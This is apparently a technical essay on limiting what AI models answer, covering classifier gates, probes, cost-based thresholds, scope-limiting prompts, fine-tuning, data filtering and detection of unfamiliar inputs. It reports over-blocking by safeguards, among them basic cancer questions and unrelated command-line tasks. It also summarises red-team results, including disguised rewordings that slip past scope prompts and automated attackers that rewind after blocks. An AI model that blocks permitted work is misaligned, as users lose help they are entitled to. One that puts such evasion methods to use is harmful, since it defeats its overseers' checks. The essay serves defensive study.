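The rate for the exchange classifier is less than half that for the old system, but it is based on only two successes. If the two were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. Pooling the two newer systems lowers that probability to about 8%, which is stronger evidence but still not conclusive. The time needed to find attacks also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Testers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions in the old system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

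A gate has much more to check when the model is an agent. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested the system for 40 hours, thought that monitoring the model's reasoning was more robust than monitoring only its output, because the reasoning can show what the model is trying to do. It also warned that relying so heavily on monitoring the reasoning could create a single point of failure.

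Wider checks also cause more false blocks, which can recur within a conversation. According to Anthropic's help page, a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a block may trigger the same safeguard again because the original request is still in the conversation.

Even a gate that checks everything may act late. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for the software engine inside the Chrome browser, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), but after an average of 27 turns. Recall counted by run doesn't measure how much the model did before the flag. Many harmful tasks begin with steps that look like ordinary programming, so a gate that stopped them all immediately would also stop a lot of ordinary programming.

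### A cheap screen followed by a careful check

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the system it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by putting a smaller classifier in front of it. The small classifier checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to the large one, which determines what to refuse. A flag from the small classifier leads only to another check, so many false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

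The small classifier uses about a third as much computing power per exchange as the large one. Checking 100 exchanges with it is therefore equivalent to about 33 checks by the large classifier, and the 10 escalated exchanges add another 10. The total is 43 instead of 100, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Together with newer models and other improvements, this two-stage design reduced the safeguards' computing use by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

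The last row of the table shows that testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions in the detail that an unguarded model would give. Expert attackers outside that programme managed this with substantial effort and automated tools.

OpenAI's two stages for biology work in a similar way. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, determines where the content falls in OpenAI's taxonomy and whether the user may see it. The classifier's recall was 96.0%, and the reasoning model's was 83.8% on its harder test.

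A request has to trigger both stages before the system stops it, so the recalls multiply. Suppose users send 1,000 excluded requests and the two published figures apply to them:

- The biology classifier escalates 960 and misses 40.
- The reasoning monitor stops 83.8% of the 960, which is about 804, and misses 156.
- Overall recall is 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, and 196 requests get through.

Multiplying the two recalls assumes that the monitor does equally well on requests the biology classifier catches and on those it misses. If the two tend to miss the same requests, overall recall is higher, but it can't exceed the monitor's 83.8%. If they never miss the same request, overall recall falls to 79.8%. In both cases, the monitor limits overall recall more than the classifier does. Raising the biology classifier's recall to 99% would bring the product to only 83%, whereas raising the monitor's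 to 95% would bring it to 91%.

The 80% is an illustration, not the real system's leakage. The two recalls come from different test sets, and OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, so it probably does better on undisguised requests. OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse, so a request that passes both stages doesn't necessarily get a harmful answer.

Newer documents don't always include the figures needed for the same calculation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists attacks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give the recall of each monitoring stage. It describes an additional monitor that covers all use of the model with tools, but that monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than excluded requests from users.

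### Probes that use the model's internal activations

A separate classifier has to process the conversation from scratch, although the main model has already done so. As the main model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers. It multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

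p_t = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The extra computation is negligible because the model already produces the activations.

A probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. This makes training difficult because a harmful answer often begins with harmless sentences. A probe trained to score every token in that answer as harmful would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead used a training method that emphasizes the tokens most relevant to classifying the exchange.

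They also averaged the probe's raw totals over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. Suppose 15 tokens in a 16-token window each have a raw total of −3, and the other has +8. The odd token alone would get a probability of more than 99.9%, but the window's average is about −2.3, which corresponds to 9%.

On a fixed set of recorded attacks, probes did about as well as small separate classifiers. The two tended to detect different things, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The final system therefore screens all traffic with a probe, then uses a probe and a separate classifier together to check whatever the first step flags.

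In a trial on live traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. If the earlier figure of 23.7% carries over, the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions comparable in detail to an unguarded model's.

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow the same pattern. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get a model to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker could continue each conversation for up to 400 turns and rewind whenever it hit a block. It got Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards, to complete 57% of the tasks, but got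 Fable 5 to complete only 5%.

People had more success than one might expect from those numbers. In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two attacks that each worked on a single task, and no universal ones. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 itself and within a few hours got it to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it through a long one.

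The competition's participants couldn't use automated tools through Anthropic's API or rewind a blocked conversation, and the institute's testers were specialists. I would be wary of treating a public competition that finds little as evidence of what the best attackers can do. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the competition had to use a different probe from Fable 5's.

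### Choosing the threshold from the costs

A developer can also set the threshold by comparing the losses from the two kinds of error. Let L be the average loss from letting an excluded request through and c the average loss from stopping a permitted one. Let p be the probability that a request is excluded, given everything the gate has checked.

Stopping the request does damage only if it was permitted, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. Letting it through does damage only if it was excluded, so the expected cost is pL. Stopping is better when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

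p > c / (c + L)

| Cost of a miss compared with a false block | Stop the request if p exceeds |
|---|---:|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 100 times | 0.99% |
| 1,000 times | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% |

If a miss is a thousand times worse than a false block, the classifier should block a request even when it is 99.8% likely to be harmless. This difference in harm justifies a safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier launches.

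The formula suggests two reasons for widening it. A more capable model can do more damage, which raises L. Sending blocked users to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them lowers c, and if c falls tenfold, the threshold falls almost tenfold.

The gate from the opening example caught 990 of 1,000 excluded requests but also stopped 19,980 permitted ones. If L is 1,000c, the loss is 19,980c from the false blocks and 10,000c from the ten misses, or 29,980c in total. Without a gate, the loss would be 1,000,000c. By this measure the gate is well worth having, even though fewer than one in twenty of its blocks is correct.

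The result also depends heavily on L and the base rate. In the same example, blocking all million requests would produce a loss of 999,000c, slightly less than the loss with no gate. So a developer who believed that one request in a thousand was excluded, and that each miss was a thousand times worse than a false block, would have no reason to release the model without a gate. The base rate for serious weapons work is presumably far lower, but nobody knows it precisely.

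L, the loss from a miss, should include only the harm that the model adds. If a search engine or a rival model would give the same help, L is small and the threshold should be higher. The same words can also have a higher p when they come from a user with a suspicious history. Consistent with this, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when users are flagged as potentially high risk.

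### Where the cost formula breaks down

The formula needs a true probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. If a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of excluded and permitted examples, and its scores are accurate for that mixture, a score of 50% means the text is equally typical of both groups. In traffic where only one request in a thousand is excluded, a request with that score has a 0.1% chance of being excluded, and a request with a score of 99% has only about a 9% chance. A developer who applied the 0.1% threshold directly to the raw scores would block almost everything.

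A developer who knows the base rate can correct for it, but checking the result takes a lot of labeling. If requests have a 0.1% true probability of belonging to the excluded class, a reviewer would have to label about 10,000 of them to find ten that do, and the estimate could still easily be off by half.

The formula treats p as a fixed property of a request, but attackers will rewrite their requests until the score drops below the threshold. Requests that score just below it then become more dangerous than requests with the same scores were in the test data. An error rate measured last month may be out of date because someone has studied the gate since.

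Anthropic argues that a wide margin also helps here. A weak attack may only get requests from the outer part of the margin past the classifier, and those were probably harmless anyway. Getting requests from the dangerous core through takes a much stronger attack. I find this plausible for small changes in wording, but a wide margin offers little protection against a universal attack, which can get requests from the core through directly.

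False blocks mostly hurt users, while a successful weapons attack would mostly hurt people who have never used the model. The developer chooses the threshold but bears only part of either harm. It could set the threshold too high because it fears losing customers, or too low because one public scandal would hurt it more than wrongly blocking thousands of biologists.

Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-model-development classifiers block before the model has produced any output, including harmless requests blocked by mistake. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks more expensive, and Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

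### Fable 5's launch setting

At launch, Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests, but the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions because most people rarely ask about those subjects. Users who did ask about them were diverted far more often than the average user.

Business Insider reported in *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) that basic questions about cancer triggered the switch to the weaker model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" to deploy Fable 5 safely, and that the safeguards would block most queries connected with biology work.

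The cost formula supports only part of that reply. It can justify blocking a request with a small chance of being dangerous, but for a basic question about cancer that chance must be far below even a 0.1% threshold. More likely, the launch classifier couldn't reliably separate such questions from dangerous ones. If a crude classifier gives cancer and virology questions the same score, the gate has to treat them alike, and a dangerous minority can get them all blocked.

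This is consistent with Anthropic's own account that it launched with a very broad classifier and introduced a more precise one in August. Some of the false blocks at launch therefore resulted from releasing early, and better training could remove them without increasing risk.

DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards. Diverting questions to a weaker model can't easily explain a drop that large, since the much older Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the same benchmark. Some of the blocked questions probably counted as wrong answers.

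The effect was smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The combined rate of 22.0% implies the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, three times the upper limit Anthropic reported for ordinary sessions.

Later versions still block some harmless work. In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 alongside Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because cybersecurity safeguards triggered on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's, while allowing some searches for vulnerabilities.

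Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2 in November. The figure of under 5% of sessions describes Fable 5 in June, before the company retrained its classifiers, so it may not apply to the current model.

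## Making the model itself stay within its scope

Some deployments have no separate gate and rely on the model itself to decline requests outside its scope. For example, a bank can build a customer assistant on another company's model and write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. The prompt might instruct the model to answer questions about accounts and cards and to decline everything else, including requests for poetry.

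The instruction takes little effort to write, and the bank can move the boundary by editing a sentence. The weakness is that developers train these models to help with almost anything, and the instruction has to override that training.

### Asking 21 assistants the wrong questions

For *OffTopicEval* (2025), Lei, Gumma and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for banking, medical appointments and human resources. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't do, a stock reply for off-topic requests and example answers. They ran the assistants on 20 open-weight models and six closed ones.

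In each language, every assistant got 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 off-topic ones from a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A language model also reworded the off-topic questions to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping the same answer.

The overall score combines the share of in-scope questions accepted, A, with the share of off-topic questions refused, R:

score = 2AR / (A + R)

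This is the harmonic mean, which gives zero both to an assistant that answers everything and to one that refuses everything. R averages the refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions, so a model that accepts every in-scope question, refuses every plain off-topic one and answers every disguised one still scores 67%. The separate rates, shown here for English, are more informative.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
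|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Open-weight* | | | | |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 78% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24% |
| *Closed* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89% |
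| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60% |

The main comparison covers twelve open models, two from each of six families. On average, they accepted 88% of in-scope questions and refused 70% of plain off-topic questions, but only 26% of disguised ones. The best closed models did far better, but Lei and colleagues still got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question by rewording it further.

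Reasoning before answering raised one Qwen-3 model's refusal rate on disguised questions from 24% to 93%, but cut a similar-sized model's refusal rate on plain questions from 97% to 38%.

Qwen-3 (235B) refused 28.7% of disguised questions in English, 39.6% in Chinese and 61.6% in Hindi, while accepting at least 97% of in-scope questions in all three languages. Lei and colleagues translated the disguised questions from English, which may have weakened the disguise. Mistral's refusals of disguised questions also rose, to 96.8% in Hindi, but it wrongly refused about half of the in-scope questions in Hindi too. Gemma-3 (27B) refused fewer plain off-topic questions in Chinese (50%) than in English (94%). A bank therefore can't assume that a prompt tested in English will work for customers who use other languages.

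Answering one off-topic question also made the model more likely to answer others. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of undisguised off-topic questions, but it refused only 53.0% of them after it had answered a disguised one.

### Repeating the policy or the question

Lei and colleagues tried two versions of a reminder added after each user message. The first was an instruction to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The second was an instruction to rewrite the question in its shortest form and then respond, which tends to remove the disguise from an off-topic question. Each cell below gives the share of in-scope questions accepted, then the share of disguised off-topic questions refused.

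| Model | No reminder | Question restated | Policy reminder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% / 4.2% | 91.4% / 37.1% | 98.3% / 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% / 63.4% | 98.4% / 74.5% | 98.2% / 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% / 37.3% | 81.9% / 70.6% | 56.6% / 93.8% |

The policy reminder worked very well for Llama-3.3 but would do far more harm than good with Flash-Lite. If a bank received 10,000 messages, 200 of them disguised off-topic requests, the reminder would make Flash-Lite catch about 113 more of those requests but also wrongly refuse about 3,930 more ordinary questions.

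A reminder can raise refusals by making the model readier to refuse everything, or by making it better at telling the two kinds of question apart. According to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which concerns harmful requests, system prompts mainly do the former. Signal detection theory separates the two effects with a measure of discrimination:

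d′ = z(share of off-topic questions refused) − z(share of in-scope questions refused)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. By the table's figures, the policy reminder raises Flash-Lite's d′ only from 1.5 to 1.7, so most of its extra refusals come from general caution. Llama-3.3's d′ rises from 0.9 to 3.2, which is a real improvement in discrimination.

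### Rules that sit close to the job

An exam question is plainly unrelated to the work of a bank's assistant, but companies also forbid subjects much closer to an assistant's job, such as rival cars for a carmaker's assistant. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated eight organisations with lists of permitted and forbidden subjects, and tried several ways of enforcing them. The figures below are the shares of requests that GPT-5 handled correctly.

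| Set-up | Plain permitted | Permitted but looks forbidden | Plain forbidden | Disguised forbidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System prompt | 99.8% | 96.6% | 13.0% | 3.3% |
| Stronger instruction to refuse | 99.4% | 96.4% | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| Eight worked examples | 100.0% | 97.5% | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| Separate classifier | 94.7% | 37.2% | 96.7% | 54.2% |

GPT-5 scored 13.0% on plain forbidden requests, far below its 98.4% on plain off-topic exam questions. The closeness of the subjects probably explains part of the gap. Choi and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and they marked a response as correct only if it both refused and kept to the policy. In 61–65% of their failures on disguised requests, closed models broke the second condition by stating a refusal and then supplying the forbidden content.

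The separate classifier was a small general-purpose model that had the policy in its instructions but no special training. It caught nearly all the plain forbidden requests and about half of the disguised ones, but it caused failures on almost two-thirds of the permitted requests that only looked forbidden.

Newer models handle single rules well. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants for 30 simulated companies, using models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models made errors on 2–4% of requests that involved one rule, but on 16–49% of requests that combined several. GPT-5.5 did best. *Compass* used different tests, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much models improved.

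One combined request was about diabetes and what to have for lunch. The company's rules let the assistant describe the company's products but not give personal medical advice, so the right response was a partial answer. Liu and colleagues chose combinations likely to expose failures, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer failures. But combined requests are common. Of 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one rule. The chatbots of three American city governments mishandled 44 of the 90 combined requests the researchers sent them.

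A gate that passes or stops whole requests can't solve this problem, however good it is. If it stops the lunch question, it withholds product information that the customer is entitled to, and if it lets the question through, the model still has to follow the rules and leave out medical advice.

### Training a model to do less

A developer who finds instructions too weak can train the model to refuse off-topic requests. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues trained small open models to accept certain tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and to reject the rest.

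In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples that give correct answers to permitted requests and "I cannot answer that" to the others. Preference training uses pairs of responses, each made up of a refusal and a real answer. It makes the refusal more likely relative to the answer when the request is off-topic, and does the reverse when the request is permitted.

Circuit breakers work on the model's activations, the internal numbers that probes also use. Let r(x) be the original model's activations for an input x, and r′(x) those of the model in training. The method minimises a weighted sum of two penalties:

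- For permitted inputs, ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖², which grows as the activations drift from the originals.
- For off-topic inputs, max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x))), which is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training leaves the model's processing of permitted inputs roughly unchanged and turns the activations for off-topic inputs away from their original direction. The model can then no longer process off-topic inputs normally, so its output breaks down. A developer would want to detect the broken output and show the customer a refusal instead.

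The best method depended on the off-topic examples available for training. In one experiment, the permitted tasks all involved language, such as summarising and writing stories, and the only off-topic training examples were mathematics and programming. Yunis and colleagues also tested the models on other kinds of off-topic request.

| Method | Permitted requests refused | Familiar off-topic kinds refused | New off-topic kinds refused |
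|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Supervised fine-tuning almost eliminated false blocks, but the fine-tuned model refused fewer new kinds of off-topic request than a model given only the system prompt. Results varied a lot between tests. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its job. Supervised fine-tuning gave the best results when the training data included varied off-topic examples.

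Circuit breakers also withstood adversarial prompts better than the other methods, but small changes in the training settings could greatly change their performance. Varied examples are usually easy to collect, so Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with supervised fine-tuning or a probe. Most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples.

Later work supports training but suggests caution about circuit breakers. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on seven of their eight organisations and tested it on the other, a telecoms company. The model correctly refused 60–62% of disguised forbidden requests, up from 0%, with little loss on permitted ones, so some of the skill carried over to rules it had not trained on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons, but the effect quickly wore off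 when they trained the models further on unrelated text. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could accidentally remove the restriction.

### Removing the ability

A developer can also try to release a model that lacks the unwanted ability, either by filtering the subject out of the training data or by unlearning, which means further training to erase what a model has already learned. Neither method is much use to a bank worried about poetry, since the bank didn't train the model and needs it to write fluent prose. Researchers mostly study these methods as protection against dangerous knowledge.

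In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained a classifier to mark medical words and phrases, then hid these from the models during training and left the rest of each document in place. Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, very small by current standards.

The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse in biology, the nearest permitted subject, and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

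The effects of filtering also lasted longer than those of unlearning. Rathi and Radford applied a leading unlearning method to another model, then retrained it and the filtered model on medical text. The filtered model needed 13 times as much text to regain normal performance. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats when training larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and these similarly resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of such text. They could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering protects less well when a model can search the web.

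A model that knows nothing about a subject may still answer questions about it. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but completely false medical answers. Filtering can thus replace a dangerous ability with an unreliable one, so the developer still needs the model to refuse. Refusal was easy to train. After refusal training, the filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals on other subjects.

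Finer distinctions are harder for the filtered models, which were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that refusal is more precise when a model retains more knowledge of the hazardous subject. A model without virology might recognise a virology question but struggle to separate vaccine work from weapons work. The paper's method keeps hazardous text in the training data and labels it instead of removing it. The paper also warns that unlearning may damage knowledge of related subjects.

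The largest drawback of removing an ability is that permitted users lose it too. If Anthropic had filtered virology out of the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, a vaccine researcher would need a second model, even with a certificate or background check.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes one way to produce both a public version of a model and a version for trusted users. The developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training, then deletes those parameters from the public version only. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users' sessions access to a restricted database as a partial substitute, since a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct, because restoring knowledge left out of a large model means training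 the model again, whereas a developer who finds that a classifier blocks too much can retrain just the classifier.

### When an instruction is enough

An instruction in the prompt is probably enough to stop a bank's assistant from writing poetry. An occasional poem would do the bank very little harm, few customers will try hard to get one, and the three leading closed models of 2025 refused at least 95% of plain off-topic questions. The bank should still test its own prompt and model in every language it offers, and count both the poems the assistant writes and the customers it wrongly turns away.

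Requests for investment advice are harder for the same bank to exclude, because they resemble permitted questions about its products, customers have a real reason to keep asking, and one bad answer could bring legal trouble. A separate gate is worth having here if the bank trains it on permitted questions that look forbidden. For help with weapons, where a single miss could be catastrophic, no result for instructions alone is close to good enough. In both cases the model should keep its instructions even with a gate in front of it, because it may refuse some of what the gate misses and some requests need a partial answer.

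## Detecting unfamiliar inputs that nobody listed

An instruction or a trained classifier works from someone's description of what to exclude. But a bank's assistant, for example, will get requests that nobody described, because customers don't know exactly what it can do. If the assistant matches every request to the closest service on its list, a customer who asks for something unsupported may get the wrong service.

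Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced the CLINC150 dataset in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* to measure this problem. It contains 22,500 requests that fit one of 150 supported "intents", such as transferring money, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests that fit none, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Some of the out-of-scope requests came from crowd workers who tried to write for a supported intent and failed. Others came from prompts about new topics, though only about 69% of the requests workers wrote from those prompts were out of scope.

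After training on 100 out-of-scope examples, BERT, an early language model, identified the right intent for 96.9% of supported requests but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. The most any system recognised was 66%, after training on 250 out-of-scope examples.

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data the model was trained or tested on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes far inputs, such as vehicles for a model trained on animals, from near ones, such as new dog breeds for a model trained on other breeds. If the bank's assistant can only make transfers, a question about sports is a far input and a request to reverse a transfer is a near one.

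### Four scores for unfamiliarity

Most detectors use numbers that a trained classifier already computes. For each intent c, the classifier produces a raw score f_c(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c|x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these probabilities. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the same logits differently, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input:

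E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Suppose one request has logits of 10, 7 and 5, and another has 3, 0 and −2. Both have an MSP of about 95%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Their energies are about −10.1 and −3.1, so the second request is less familiar by the energy score.

Distance scores use the classifier's internal representation, z(x), usually the list of numbers it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance to intent c is:

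D_c(x) = √[(z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average position of familiar inputs with that intent, and the matrix Σ describes how widely they vary in each direction. The detector uses the distance to the nearest intent. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z(x) to the k-th closest stored example. It requires no assumption about the shape of a cluster, but the developer has to store the examples.

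Suppose the representation has only two numbers and the assistant supports only transfers. Familiar transfer requests form a bell-shaped cluster centred on (4, 3), with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. In two dimensions, the share of these requests whose Mahalanobis distance from the centre exceeds t is exp(−t²/2). This equals 5% at t = 2.45, so a threshold of 2.45 passes 95% of familiar requests.

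| Request | Position | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Oddly worded transfer | (7, 3) | 3.0 | 1.5 | Pass |
| Sports results | (4, 5) | 2.0 | 4.0 | Stop |
| Reversing a transfer | (5, 3.2) | 1.0 | 0.6 | Pass |

The sports request is closer to the centre than the odd transfer in ordinary distance, but it lies in a direction where familiar requests hardly vary. The request to reverse a transfer passes the check because its wording puts it in the middle of the cluster. With real data, the developer can avoid assuming a bell curve by sorting the distances of 1,000 held-back familiar requests from smallest to largest and setting the threshold at the 950th.

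*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) describes a gate of this kind that represents each request as 384 numbers. It gives each intent two clusters, because people word the same request in different ways, and passes a request that falls inside any cluster's boundary. On CLINC150, the paper sets each boundary at the average distance from the cluster's centre plus half a standard deviation. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, about 31% of a cluster's own training requests fall outside its boundary, although another cluster may accept some of them.

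### How well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar

Two measures are standard. AUROC here is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that leak through the gate when its threshold passes 95% of familiar ones, a false-block rate of 5%. "Recall" refers to the familiar inputs. Guessing gives an FPR@95 of 95%.

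Most tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, as the familiar data. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried 21 detectors on many sets of unfamiliar images. These are the best results for a strong image classifier, EVA02-L:

| Unfamiliar images | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% |
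| NINCO, checked to remove familiar objects | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, mislabelled images from ImageNet itself | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The last set contains 655 photographs that ImageNet's makers had put in the wrong category, such as a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Many show something closely related to a familiar category. The AUROC on this set is 84.2%, yet about two-thirds of the images would go undetected.

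The table also makes the detectors look better than they would in use, because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best one for each set after seeing the results. A developer has to choose before the unfamiliar inputs arrive, and the best choice varies. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that on ResNet-50, an older classifier, Mahalanobis distance let through 73.8% of iNaturalist images, compared with 31.3% for energy and 43.3% for MSP. On textures, Mahalanobis distance did best of the three, letting through 42.8%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that the pairing of classifier and detector alone accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance, and that making a classifier more accurate could make detection worse.

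Low base rates are a problem here too. If 0.1% of inputs were unfamiliar and a gate performed as well as the best detector did on OpenImage-O, more than 98% of the inputs it stopped would be familiar.

### Lessons from deployed assistants

*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the out-of-scope detector in IBM's platform for building customer assistants. The platform had more than 10,000 customers and 100,000 deployed models at the time. Customers improve their assistants by trial and error, so the detector had to train within a minute. At run time, the platform had 10 milliseconds to identify the intent, check whether the input was in scope and do its other language processing.

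The out-of-scope requests that are hardest to detect concern the same business as the supported ones. Low confidence is also a poor sign that a request is out of scope. For example, "I need to talk to a agent about my retirement account" fits two supported intents, reaching an agent and retirement accounts. The classifier may split its probability between them, and a threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) could then reject a request that is in scope.

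Qian and colleagues instead reduce the classifier's confidence according to the request's distance from the nearest stored example. For distances of at least 0.5, the formula is:

final confidence = (1 − distance) × original confidence

A request with 90% confidence and a distance of 0.8 ends up at 18%, just below the platform's default threshold of 20%. At a distance of 0.6, it would end up at 36% and pass. Few customers change the default, so IBM has to choose a threshold that works reasonably well for thousands of businesses.

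Across the test sets, the distance method caught 79.3% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 65.2% for a threshold on the classifier's highest confidence. It was also slightly more accurate on supported requests. Some of the gain may come from out-of-scope examples, which only the distance method could use.

A general language model can do the same job if its prompt lists the supported intents. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, given no training examples, with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that they trained on CLINC150. They conclude that Claude is far better at recognising out-of-scope requests. The false-block rates and d′ (the discrimination measure used earlier for system prompts) below are calculated from their published recall and F1 scores.

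| Model | Out-of-scope requests caught | Supported requests wrongly stopped | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa | 58.1% | 0.2% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6% | 3.5% | 2.9 |

By this measure, the two models distinguish supported from out-of-scope requests about equally well, but Claude labels more requests out of scope. If 100 of 10,000 requests were out of scope, Claude would catch about 28 more of them than RoBERTa but wrongly reject about 325 more supported requests. RoBERTa might reach a similar recall if it were set to reject requests more readily.

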